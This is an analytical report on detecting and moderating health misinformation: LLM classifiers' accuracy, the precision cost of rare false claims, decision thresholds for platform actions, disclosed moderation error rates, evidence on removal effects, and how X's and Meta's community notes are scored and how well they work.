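A video can make a false claim in speech, in a caption or through its images. *RELIANCE* examined 336 TikTok videos, collected by searching for answers to questions about pregnancy and the months after birth. An LLM transcribed the speech, on-screen text and visual content, and clinicians labelled the health claims in the transcripts. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate, and roughly half of those were harmful.

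The LLMs did about 15% worse at finding inaccuracies in a whole video than at judging a single claim from it. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 84.2% of whole videos correctly, while always answering "accurate" would have been right about 59% of the time. Larger Qwen models did little better than small ones. Splitting a video into claims and checking each one should therefore help, although this could remove the context that gives a story its meaning.

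Newer models can process the video itself, which matters because a transcript may leave out things that make a false claim convincing. *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation* (2025) covers 152 health advice videos from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, mostly about nutrition and supplements. In the misleading ones, professional titles, slides and charts often appeared alongside appeals to fear and links to products for sale. In *MMMMM*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) studied posts on X in seven languages and found that vaccine misinformation was especially likely to use images from news outlets to appear credible.

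A professional title or a chart is poor evidence of misinformation on its own, since a real doctor may use them too. *Child and Adolescent Mental Health Misinformation on TikTok* (Testart Aguirre, Ilies and Hudon, 2026) tried to detect misinformation in 122 videos without analysing what anyone said in them. The model used the topic, the length, the number of hashtags, whether the presenter stated a professional qualification, and counts of likes, comments, favourites and shares. It caught two thirds of the 21 misleading videos, but about two in three of its flags were wrong. Its F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.29 for flagging every video.

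Topic alone would also be an unreliable sign of misinformation. Eleven of the 27 videos about autism contained misinformation, the most of any topic, but a tool that learnt to flag every video about autism would wrongly flag the other 16.

### Accurate posts that mislead

In early 2021 many Facebook users saw a link to a *Chicago Tribune* article with the headline "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which added that the CDC was investigating why. Like post D, the headline describes two real events and lets readers infer that one caused the other. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

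Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in the journal *Science* in 2024 that links like this did far more to discourage vaccination than the misinformation fact-checkers had flagged. Their method combines how persuasive a link is with how many people saw it:

average effect per user = Σ (views of a link × effect of one view) / number of users

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the main steps:

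1. The researchers showed each of 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 false items that fact-checkers had debunked. They asked about willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after. One false item lowered it by 1.5 percentage points on average.
2. They repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.
3. Other people rated the headlines for features such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. Only one feature consistently predicted the effect, which was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Once the researchers took this into account, it made no significant difference whether the headline was false.
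4. They used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine. Facebook users had publicly shared each of these more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021.
5. They multiplied each predicted effect by the number of views in data that Facebook had released, and compared the totals for flagged and unflagged links.

The flagged links received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of all the links, or 0.3%. According to the final estimates in CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. The estimate for unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine was a drop of 2.28 points, about 46 times as large.

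The first estimate can be checked roughly. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so 8.7 million views that each lowered intentions by 1.5 points would produce an average drop of 8.7 × 1.5 / 233, or about 0.06 points per user. The *Tribune* link alone had 54.9 million views, so it would have done as much damage as all the flagged links together if each view lowered intentions by only about 0.2 points.

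The size of the effect is much less certain than the difference in views. The researchers measured what people said they intended to do straight after reading a headline, not whether they got vaccinated. Survey participants also have to look at a headline that they might scroll past on Facebook. Multiplying by views assumes that the tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. Testing only headlines is less of a problem, since more than 90% of people read nothing else when browsing social media, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*.

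Allen and her colleagues also estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged links. This figure is even less certain, and Allen calls it a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

The comparison still looks sound for links. The two groups would have equal effects only if the researchers had overestimated the effect of the unflagged links 46 times more than that of the flagged ones. But they had no data on videos, photos and text posted directly on Facebook, where the mix of false and merely misleading content could differ.

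The result also does not show that fact-checking is useless. Flagged links may have had few views partly because Facebook moved them down the feed, as VaccineNation notes. Some unflagged links may also have been false, since fact-checkers cannot check everything. Links from low-credibility websites had 5.1% of all views, about 16 times as many as the flagged links, but most of the estimated harm came from mainstream news outlets.

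Even a perfect fact-checking model would not flag the *Tribune* headline, because the headline is true. A platform could instead train a classifier to detect whether a post suggests that a vaccine is harmful, the feature that best predicted the effect. That classifier would catch the headline and post D, but it would also flag post F and true reports of side effects.

Hiding everything it flagged would therefore be a bad policy. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ? (2025)*, a French thesis, argues against concluding from the estimate that mainstream media should not publish vaccine-sceptical content. Many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate, and hiding them could increase distrust of the media and public institutions.

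Rand suggests that journalists ask whether a headline is likely to mislead readers, as well as whether it is true. Allen wants platforms to prioritize reviewing posts from the accounts with the most followers, according to MIT Sloan. A classifier for suggested harm could help by picking out widely seen posts for a person to review. That person could leave the *Tribune* link up and add that nobody had yet established why the doctor died.

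## From a score to a label, a demotion or a removal

Once a tool has scored a post, the platform can send the post to a reviewer, label it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or remove it. How many harmless posts these actions affect depends partly on the tool and partly on how rare false health claims are.

### Why rare claims lead to many wrong flags

Suppose a feed has N posts and the prevalence of false health claims is p. A tool with a recall of r makes N × p × r right flags. If it wrongly flags a share f of all the other posts, its false-alarm rate, it also makes N × (1 − p) × f wrong ones. In the formula for precision, N cancels out:

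precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In a million posts with a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 make a false health claim. A tool with a recall of 90% finds 9,000 of them. Its precision then depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99 | 98.9% |

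With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the tool wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless posts, over five times the number of false posts it finds. On a test set in which half the posts are false, the same tool would have a precision of 94.7%. Precision falls further when false claims are rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, more than half of the flags would be wrong even for the tool with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

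Researchers call this uneven mix of categories class imbalance. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities*, state that 86.1% of 36 studies did not deal with it adequately. That figure is probably a mistake, because in the same passage they say that 86.1% of the studies used suitable measures such as precision, recall or F1, and they name only three that fell short. Most of the studies were about fake accounts or fake news, and only two concerned health.

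Even a suitable measure can give misleading results if the test data are artificially balanced. In one reviewed study, researchers kept only as many genuine accounts as spammers. Balancing the data this way can help a classifier learn, but the precision measured on such data will be higher than the classifier would achieve on a real feed.

### A measured case

*Building an analytical framework for tobacco-related information on social media* (Han, Feng and Ling, 2025) compared ChatGPT 4.0 with human readers. Three researchers read 600 tweets about tobacco and vaping and judged 58 of them misleading. ChatGPT flagged 21 tweets, only eight of which were among the 58. Its precision was 38% and its recall 14%, and it wrongly flagged 13 of the other 542 tweets, or 2.4%.

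In a larger sample of 8,427 tweets, ChatGPT flagged 557 and the researchers confirmed 121, a precision of 22%. They did not search this sample for misses, so its recall is unknown. (The two sets of confirmed tweets add up to 179, but the paper gives a total of 169, so one of the counts may be slightly off.)

Nearly a tenth of the first sample was misleading, far more than in an ordinary feed. At a prevalence of 1%, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 5%.

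The comparison probably understates how well ChatGPT could have done. The researchers had agreed that "vaping is totally safe" was misinformation but that a person's account of quitting cigarettes by vaping was not, unless it generalised to everyone. ChatGPT instead worked from criteria it had written itself and a list of sample false claims, and the researchers chose not to refine its instructions. Newer models with better instructions would probably catch more, as GPT-4o did with cancer posts, but they would still need a very low false-alarm rate.

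### A threshold for each action

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, quoted in Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022), argues that moderation will always involve error, so one question is "which kinds of errors should be preferred". The answer depends on the action, because wrongly removing a post does more damage than wasting a minute of a reviewer's time.

Let q be the probability that a post is false, B the benefit of acting on it if it is, and C the cost of acting on it if it is harmless. Acting is worthwhile when qB is greater than (1 − q)C, which means when

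q > C / (B + C)

The ratios in this table are invented, and a platform would have to settle on its own.

| Action | What a mistake does | C compared with B | Act when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a reviewer | Wastes some of the reviewer's time | One ninth | 10% |
| Label as false | Discredits a true post, in public | 4 times | 80% |
| Demote | Hides a true post, often without the author noticing | 9 times | 90% |
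| Remove | Silences the author and may lead to a suspension | 49 times | 98% |

These cut-offs apply to the least certain post that would be flagged, so the precision across all flagged posts would be higher. The order of the cut-offs is also debatable. A link to WHO's page on vaccines does little harm under a true post, so it could have a lower threshold than a label saying "false". A platform could also demote a fast-spreading post for a few hours while a reviewer looks at it, on weaker evidence than a permanent demotion would need.

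A classifier's score is often a poor estimate of q. Suppose half the posts in a classifier's training data were false, and nine in ten posts with a score of 0.9 were false, so the odds that such a post is false are 9 to 1. In a feed where only 1% of posts are false, the odds fall to 9 × 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A platform that removed every post scoring above 0.9 would remove some posts that are too unlikely to be false to justify a review. To avoid this, it can have people check a random sample of its own posts at each score and set its thresholds from the results.

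How low the first threshold can go depends on how much time reviewers have. The tool with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 58,500 posts per million. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take almost 490 hours. Meta uses LLMs to shorten the review queue by taking out posts it is sure break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

The review *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* cites Nabożny and colleagues, who argue that automatic systems for judging the credibility of health information are not precise enough to run without medical experts supervising them. At the precision ChatGPT reached on the tobacco tweets, they are clearly right about labels and removals. A platform has much better grounds for acting automatically on near-duplicates of a post that a fact-checker has already rated.

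Labels can also increase the harm done by false posts that the system misses. In a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Full Fact points to evidence that readers who see some posts labelled false may assume the unlabelled ones have been verified. In favour of labels, it cites Meta's figure that users abandoned 46% of their attempts to reshare fact-checked content. Judging the labels' effect from that figure would also require knowing how often people abandon attempts to reshare unlabelled posts.

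### Ranking by likely harm

B also varies from post to post. A false claim about who invented aspirin matters less than one that persuades parents to refuse a vaccine, and a post with half a million readers matters more than one with 200. A platform can order its review queue simply by multiplying the probability that a post is false by its expected views and the likely harm per view. If the harm per view is equal, a post with a probability of 0.5 and 500,000 expected views scores 250,000, while one with a probability of 0.95 and 200 expected views scores 190.

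Harm per view is the hardest of the three to estimate. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers and found that harm was central to how they chose claims, but that they mostly assessed it ad hoc. The researchers proposed FABLE, a structured set of questions, to make these choices more systematic.

Full Fact uses another set of questions. On any day it could check more than 200,000 potential claims. Its software narrows these to about 30, and staff then apply a model developed by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, sets out its three questions:

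1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantively false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm if they act on it?
3. Do those people have the means and the motivation to act, now or after hearing the claim again?

How many people are "enough" depends on the harm. One believer carried out the armed attack on a Washington pizza restaurant that followed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, whereas a damaging boycott takes thousands of people. One family that refuses the MMR vaccine because of the claim that it causes autism can put a child at risk, but it takes many refusals to sustain an outbreak. Parents whose child is due for the vaccine can act on the claim within days. The third question also covers repetition, because a claim that has no effect at first may change behaviour after years of circulation.

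Full Fact cites a six-month trial in 2024 to support its use of the model. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes how Cunliffe-Jones worked with staff from Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact to turn the model into two questionnaires. The first has seven questions and helps fact-checkers choose which claims to check. The second has 14 and gives a fuller assessment after the check. The trial assessed 100 false claims for possible consequences in eight fields, including physical health.

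Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the trial. They found that the first questionnaire made users think more critically about which claims to pursue and helped them notice harms they had missed. They also warned that the model was difficult to apply consistently across people and organisations.

Fact-checkers in the trial found the questions useful, but the trial does not show that the predictions were right. Cunliffe-Jones lists an independent comparison with real outcomes among the work still to do. The model is a reasonable way to order the queue of claims to check, because a poor guess only delays a check. A platform would need much better evidence before using predicted harm to justify removing posts.

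### What platforms disclose about their mistakes

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. In January 2025 the company announced that its proactive searches would mainly target illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it would rely more on users to report a post before acting.

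Meta later began to publish its precision, which it measures by having staff label a sample of the posts it has acted on, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements (*Precision*, 2025). For the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a news summary. That still meant about 36.5 million wrong actions on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

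Meta also stresses that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is compatible with one in ten of its removals being wrong. In the worked example, the tool with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 990 posts in a million, just under 0.1% of the feed, but about one in ten of its flags is wrong. The share of removals that are wrong is the relevant figure for someone whose post has disappeared.

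The number of false positives can change quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows an increase of over 100% in the last quarter of 2025. A rise does not necessarily mean worse judgement, because a company that acts on more posts makes more mistakes even if its precision stays the same, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. From 2026 they have to use a common template, which makes it easier to compare the number of decisions across platforms. TikTok reported that in the second half of 2025 its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions, according to the trade news site Global Dating Insights. In the first half of that year,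 TikTok removed about 27.8 million items in the EU (TikTok, 2025). If the second half was similar, an error rate of 2.4% would mean more than 600,000 wrong automated decisions in six months.

Appeals give another, rougher measure of how often removals are wrong. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, nearly 5%, after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The true error rate could be higher, since many people never appeal and reviewers can uphold wrong decisions.

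All these figures combine many kinds of violation. Nudity and spam are probably easier to recognise than a misleading health claim, so precision on health posts may well be lower. The figures also don't count the violations that platforms miss. A platform can raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases, and Meta reported its large fall in mistakes after it cut back enforcement.

### Which health rules remain

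Twitter, now X, stopped enforcing its medical misinformation rules on 23 November 2022, shortly after it changed owners. It can still suspend accounts and restrict posts for other reasons, such as spam or coordinated fake accounts. When an ordinary user posts a false health claim, the main remaining response is a community note.

Meta also relies on community notes in the US, and still relies on fact-checkers' notices elsewhere. Since January 2025, it has focused its proactive scanning on areas such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, so posts like B ("Those measles shots made our kids autistic") are more likely to stay up until someone reports them, even if a rule covers them.

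YouTube began removing COVID-19 misinformation in October 2020. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, published in July 2026, lists YouTube and Meta among the companies that still remove, demote or label content. TikTok's removal figures show that it also actively enforces its rules. But a platform can enforce its rules vigorously and still have no rule against a particular health claim, so this evidence does not establish whether YouTube or TikTok would remove post B in late 2026.

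### Whether enforcement reduces the spread

Earlier research on health misinformation has had mixed results. *Deterrence Effects* lists five health studies of removal, three of which found a significant effect. Both of its health studies of demotion found an effect, as did two of its three on labels and other information. These counts don't reflect the size of the effects or the quality of the studies.

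In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, one of the two studies that found no effect of removal, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They measured engagement, the total of likes, comments, shares and other reactions. They used the year before 15 November 2020 to project what would have happened without Facebook's crackdown on vaccine misinformation, and compared this with what happened up to February 2022.

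| Compared with the earlier trend | Antivaccine pages | Antivaccine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 51% lower | 68% lower |
| Engagement | 27% lower (range: 72% lower to 90% higher) | 33% higher (range: 5% to 69% higher) |

Facebook clearly reduced the number of antivaccine posts, but in groups the remaining posts attracted enough engagement to make up for the loss. For pages, the estimated range is so wide that engagement could have fallen sharply or nearly doubled. The rise in engagement in antivaccine groups was also not clearly different from the change in provaccine groups, of which there were only eight.

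Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the result to Facebook's design. Pages link to one another and can run groups, and popular posts from both reach users' feeds, so people who want antivaccine content can find it another way when Facebook removes one source. Links to the less moderated platforms BitChute, Rumble and Gab also became about three times as common. A simulation matched the later data best when removals in it moved demand to the remaining pages and groups. This explanation is plausible, but vaccines became available in the same months, and interest in arguments about them would have risen anyway.

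By February 2022, 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 12 of the 102 provaccine pages were gone. The study does not establish why each page disappeared, so the 12 provaccine pages cannot all be counted as false alarms.

Twitter's removals seem to have curbed tweets from the best-known vaccine sceptics but not vaccine scepticism across the platform. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and introduced a "five strikes" rule for repeat offenders in March 2021. The best-known American vaccine sceptics then produced a smaller share of tweets than expected from the earlier trend. But the share from all vaccine-sceptical communities grew from roughly 25% to 60% of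 the sample, and their tweets went from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200.

The sceptics' growing share does not necessarily mean that the rules failed. Health agencies and other supporters may have tweeted less about vaccines once most people who wanted a vaccine had received one, and the sceptics' share might have grown even faster without the rules. The rise in retweets per follower is harder to explain this way, and it suggests the removals did not stop the remaining posts from spreading.

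*Deterrence Effects* separates automated accounts, or bots, from people. It uses tweets from 2011 to 2021 that repeated 81 false claims about cancer, and estimates which accounts were bots with the program Botometer. It then looks for lasting changes after Twitter introduced three kinds of measures: removal in February 2017, reduced visibility in June 2018, and labels and other information in September 2020.

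| Measure | Number of bots | Posts by bots | People and their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 84% lower | 98% lower | No significant change |
| Reduced visibility | 87% lower | 86% lower | No significant change |
| Labels and information | 72% lower | No significant change | No significant change |

The drops among bots are large, but Botometer could score only two thirds of the accounts that had supported a false claim. Twitter had suspended another 14%, and most of the rest no longer existed or were private. The analysis therefore leaves out many of the accounts that removal affected most directly. The classifier that picked out supportive tweets had a precision of only 0.79, so about a fifth of the tweets counted as misinformation were probably misclassified.

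The results also don't show that people ignored the measures. The model estimates a coefficient b for each measure, and the number of accounts changes by a factor of 10 to the power b. For the effect of removal on the number of people, b was 0.233 with a standard error of 0.275. The 95% range runs from about −0.31 to 0.77, or anything from half as many people to almost six times as many. The study therefore reported no significant change, but removal could still have halved the number of people spreading these claims.

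## Community notes on health posts

A community note is a short correction that a user writes about a post. The platform displays it under the post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Users find the misleading posts and explain what is wrong with them, and software decides only which notes to display.

### From a draft to a displayed note

New contributors on X start by rating other people's notes and can write their own only after enough of their ratings have matched the eventual verdicts. A contributor who wants to correct post B ("Those measles shots made our kids autistic") then writes a note of up to 280 characters, which other contributors rate as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

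A note starts with the status "needs more ratings", and X displays it only if the status changes to "currently rated helpful". X locks the status after two weeks. X states that its staff cannot edit notes and that anyone can download the algorithm and the data.

Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, sets out similar rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Contributors must be over 18 and have had an account for more than six months, and their ratings count only after they have submitted ten. A note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Nobody can add a note to an advertisement or a private message, so notes cannot appear on rumours that parents share in private chats.

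### The scoring model

In a simple vote, the larger side of an argument could decide which notes appear. X's algorithm instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes its core, a model that predicts every rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater term i_u is high for people who find most notes helpful. The note term i_n measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side.

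The program estimates all the terms and factors from the ratings alone, without labels for which side each rater is on. It does this by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values, which is five times as heavy for μ, i_u and i_n as for the factors. The model therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and credits the note only with the rest.

X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some other tests, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. If i_n is −0.08 or lower, the note's status becomes "currently rated not helpful", according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Since late 2025, X has also run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings.

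Suppose contributors propose two notes on post B. The first is "Antivaxxers are lying again. Vaccines are safe." The second summarises WHO's review of 31 studies and links to it. The raters belong to two groups that usually disagree, one with a factor of +1 and the other with a factor of −1. The overall mean is 0.3 and every rater term is 0.

Everyone in the first group rates the first note 1, and everyone in the second group rates it 0. Without the penalties, the model has to satisfy two equations:

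0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5, so the note stays hidden. It would stay hidden even if the first group made up 90 of 100 raters and 90% of all ratings were therefore "helpful", because the equations don't depend on the size of the groups.

The second note gets a 1 from everyone in the first group and an average of 0.8 from the second. The same calculation gives i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0.1, which is good enough for display. But the penalty lowers i_n when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero:

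i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average across those ratings of the part that the other terms do not explain. In the example, r is the value i_n would have without the penalty.

| Note on post B | r | i_n with 10 ratings | i_n with 20 ratings | i_n with 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Antivaxxers are lying again" | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Summary of WHO's review | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

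The note summarizing WHO's review stays hidden with ten helpful ratings and appears with 20. Another helpful rating can lower its score, i_n. If the 21st rater finds most notes helpful and has a rater term of 0.4, the unexplained part of that person's rating is only 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, and i_n falls from 0.414 to 0.410.

The model measures whether raters agree about a note, which doesn't establish that the note is true. If the second group believed post B and rejected the summary for that reason, the summary would score no better than the insult. This could easily happen with the MMR claim, which many American adults believe. A single scale of viewpoints may also suit health posts poorly. If the scale mostly reflects party politics, a correct note about a supplement could fail because people in both parties believe the false claim it corrects.

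### How accurate the displayed notes are

The best-known evidence on health notes is a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that a team led from the University of California San Diego examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. About 640 of 45,783 notes mentioned these vaccines, and the team randomly sampled 205 of those. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist.

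Of the notes, 97% (about 200) were judged accurate, 2% (four) partly accurate and 0.5% (one) inaccurate. Given the sample size, the share with some error could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Side effects, which automated tools often get wrong, were the subject of 51% of the notes, and conspiracy theories were the subject of 37%. The 189 posts with view counts had 201 million views in total.

The sample apparently contained only notes that X had displayed, so the results do not cover the far larger number that stayed hidden. The scoring may have correctly withheld some inaccurate notes, but it may also have withheld accurate corrections. The study also did not count false posts without a note. The 97% is therefore closer to a measure of precision than of recall. The researchers could not examine whether the notes changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

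Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) are less confident in the raters. In *Beyond the Crowd*, they used LLMs to check whether health notes represented their sources correctly, and concluded that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This finding and the high accuracy in the *JAMA* sample can both be right, because the notes they checked cover many health topics besides COVID-19 vaccines, and an LLM may be stricter than a doctor about how a note uses its source. But the high accuracy may not hold for less familiar subjects, where raters cannot easily spot an error.

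### Delays and missing notes

Wu and colleagues also measured how long notes take, using 30,791 English notes on 25,484 health posts up to August 2025.

| Share of cases at least this fast | From the post to its first note | From the first note to a first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 50% | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 75% | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| 90% | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

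The reported median delay of 17.6 hours is the sum of two medians, the wait for a note and the wait for a verdict on that note. The median of the total time could be somewhat different, since the posts that wait longest for a note are not necessarily the ones that wait longest for a verdict. More importantly, most health notes never appear, because 87.9% never received a verdict and the verdict can also be "not helpful".

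The delay matters most when many false posts appear at once. Wu and colleagues found that the number of health posts with proposed notes rose sharply around news events, including outbreaks and disputes over vaccine policy. An old claim like the one about MMR can return at these times and reach most of its audience on the first day.

In a slightly later collection, Fu and colleagues found 48,295 English health notes on 40,116 posts. Only 6,336 notes (13.1%) had a verdict by October 2025, with 4,874 rated helpful and 1,462 not helpful. X therefore displayed about one in ten of the notes. The two teams share several members and used the same public data, so their results are not independent.

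Health notes do not seem to be published much less often than notes on other subjects. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes on all subjects from November 2025 to August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7%. Some of the rest were rightly left unpublished, and some posts attract several notes when one is enough. But Laprevotte cites an earlier finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any.

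Many notes probably remain unpublished because too few people rate them. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that passed the other main tests, Laprevotte estimates that a third would reach 0.40 if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Of the notes in this third that were at least 180 days old, 69% had received no more ratings from established raters after their first three days. Contributors also become less likely to write again if X does not publish their first note, so a low publication rate may reduce how many notes are written in future.

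Coverage is lower still in smaller languages. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of notes on X across languages, found that 10.9% of notes were rated helpful on average in languages with over 1,000 notes, but only 7.3% in languages with 100 to 999. Polish had the lowest rate of the larger languages, at 5.8%. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes. To be rated helpful, a note in one of these languages needs raters who can read it and who disagree with one another often enough for the model to place them on its scale.

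All of these figures cover only posts on which somebody wrote a note. The news site Indicator instead examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about the health benefits of nicotine pouches. Other false posts may carry notes even less often, because contributors would have no AFP article to use as evidence.

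Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labelled under its US fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's and needs time. Both claims about coverage can be true, because contributors may write many notes on posts that professional fact-checkers would never have chosen, such as harmless fake photos, and few on vaccines. Meta's comparison is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts the copies that software labelled after fact-checkers had rated the original post. Those copies could far outnumber the originals. Indicator's figures suggest that notes rarely appear under the Instagram posts most likely to harm people's health, which matters more than the total number of notes.

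### Effect on the spread of a post

People share a post much less once a note appears on it. Laprevotte puts the reduction in resharing at 45–62%, citing three studies. In one of them, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared each post that received a note with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of similar posts that imitates how the post would have spread without the note. They estimated the note's effect from the gap that opened after it appeared. This is better evidence than a direct comparison of posts with and without notes, because X tends to publish notes on posts that attract attention. The posts covered many subjects, so the effect on health posts could be larger or smaller.

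The effect over a post's whole lifetime is smaller because notes appear late. In two of the studies that Laprevotte cites, about 80% of a post's engagement happened before its note became visible. A note that cuts the remaining 20% by 45–62% prevents 9–12% of the total. If notes appear on 9% of the posts for which somebody proposes one, and those posts are no more popular than the rest, notes prevent around 1% of all resharing of posts with proposed notes. The true figure is probably higher, because popular posts attract more raters. Laprevotte also cites a finding that the gradual introduction of notes on Twitter reduced overall engagement with misinformation only slightly, which is consistent with this rough estimate.

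Resharing can fall even if the platform does not lower a post's ranking. Meta states that a note does not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it. Under the fact-checking programme, Facebook also moved posts rated false down the feed, so replacing fact-checks with notes removed this demotion as well as changing who writes the correction. To partly make up for late notes, Meta notifies some people who commented on a post or reposted it before its note appeared.

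Laprevotte cites research in which people trusted community notes more than simple misinformation flags because the notes explain what is wrong. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that bare labels had no reliable effect on belief in repeated claims.

### Where contributors find their evidence

Contributors need sources, and professional fact-checkers supply some of them. In the *JAMA* sample, 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones, including news stories and fact-checking sites, and 7% cited blogs, tabloids and similar sources. CIDRAP does not give a separate figure for fact-checking sites.

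Wu and colleagues give two examples that show the range of sources people use. For a post claiming that food and drinks contain aborted fetal cells, people cited a *USA Today* fact-check and articles from the news agencies AP and Reuters. A note on homeopathy linked to Britain's National Health Service, a US government health centre, a research paper and Wikipedia. Contributors can use public health sites to correct old medical claims, such as those about homeopathy. Health agencies may not have mentioned a strange new rumour, so fact-checkers and journalists have to find out what happened, which can include calling a hospital or tracing a video to its origin.

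Notes therefore depend partly on fact-checkers, whom they have replaced at Meta in the US. If a platform stops paying fact-checkers and they publish less, contributors will have fewer articles to cite, though the available figures cannot show how many notes this would prevent. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in making this argument, but the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) reached a similar conclusion. It doubted that notes can deal with harmful misinformation on their own, partly because they depend on reliable outside information.

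### Meta's move from fact-checkers to notes

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and introduce community notes. It began testing notes that March, using X's published algorithm as a starting point. It ended fact-checking in the US once notes were live there, but continued it in other countries. According to media reports cited by the Oversight Board, Meta renewed contracts with fact-checking organisations for 2026 but reduced their funding.

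In November 2025, the Oversight Board agreed to advise Meta on which countries to leave out when it expanded community notes outside the US. Meta did not ask whether notes worked better than fact-checking. It gave the Board some confidential US figures, including the average time raters took to reach agreement, but no data detailed enough for the Board to measure the system's performance. The Board therefore relied largely on research about X and submissions from outside experts, and it neither endorsed nor opposed expansion.

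Much of the advice concerns places where the scoring model may not have the many independent, good-faith raters it needs. The Board recommended leaving out countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It also recommended leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until Meta could show that its safeguards worked, and repressive countries with weak civil societies until Meta could protect contributors' identities. In such a repressive country, a doctor who corrects a health minister's false claim could be in danger if the authorities found out who wrote the note.

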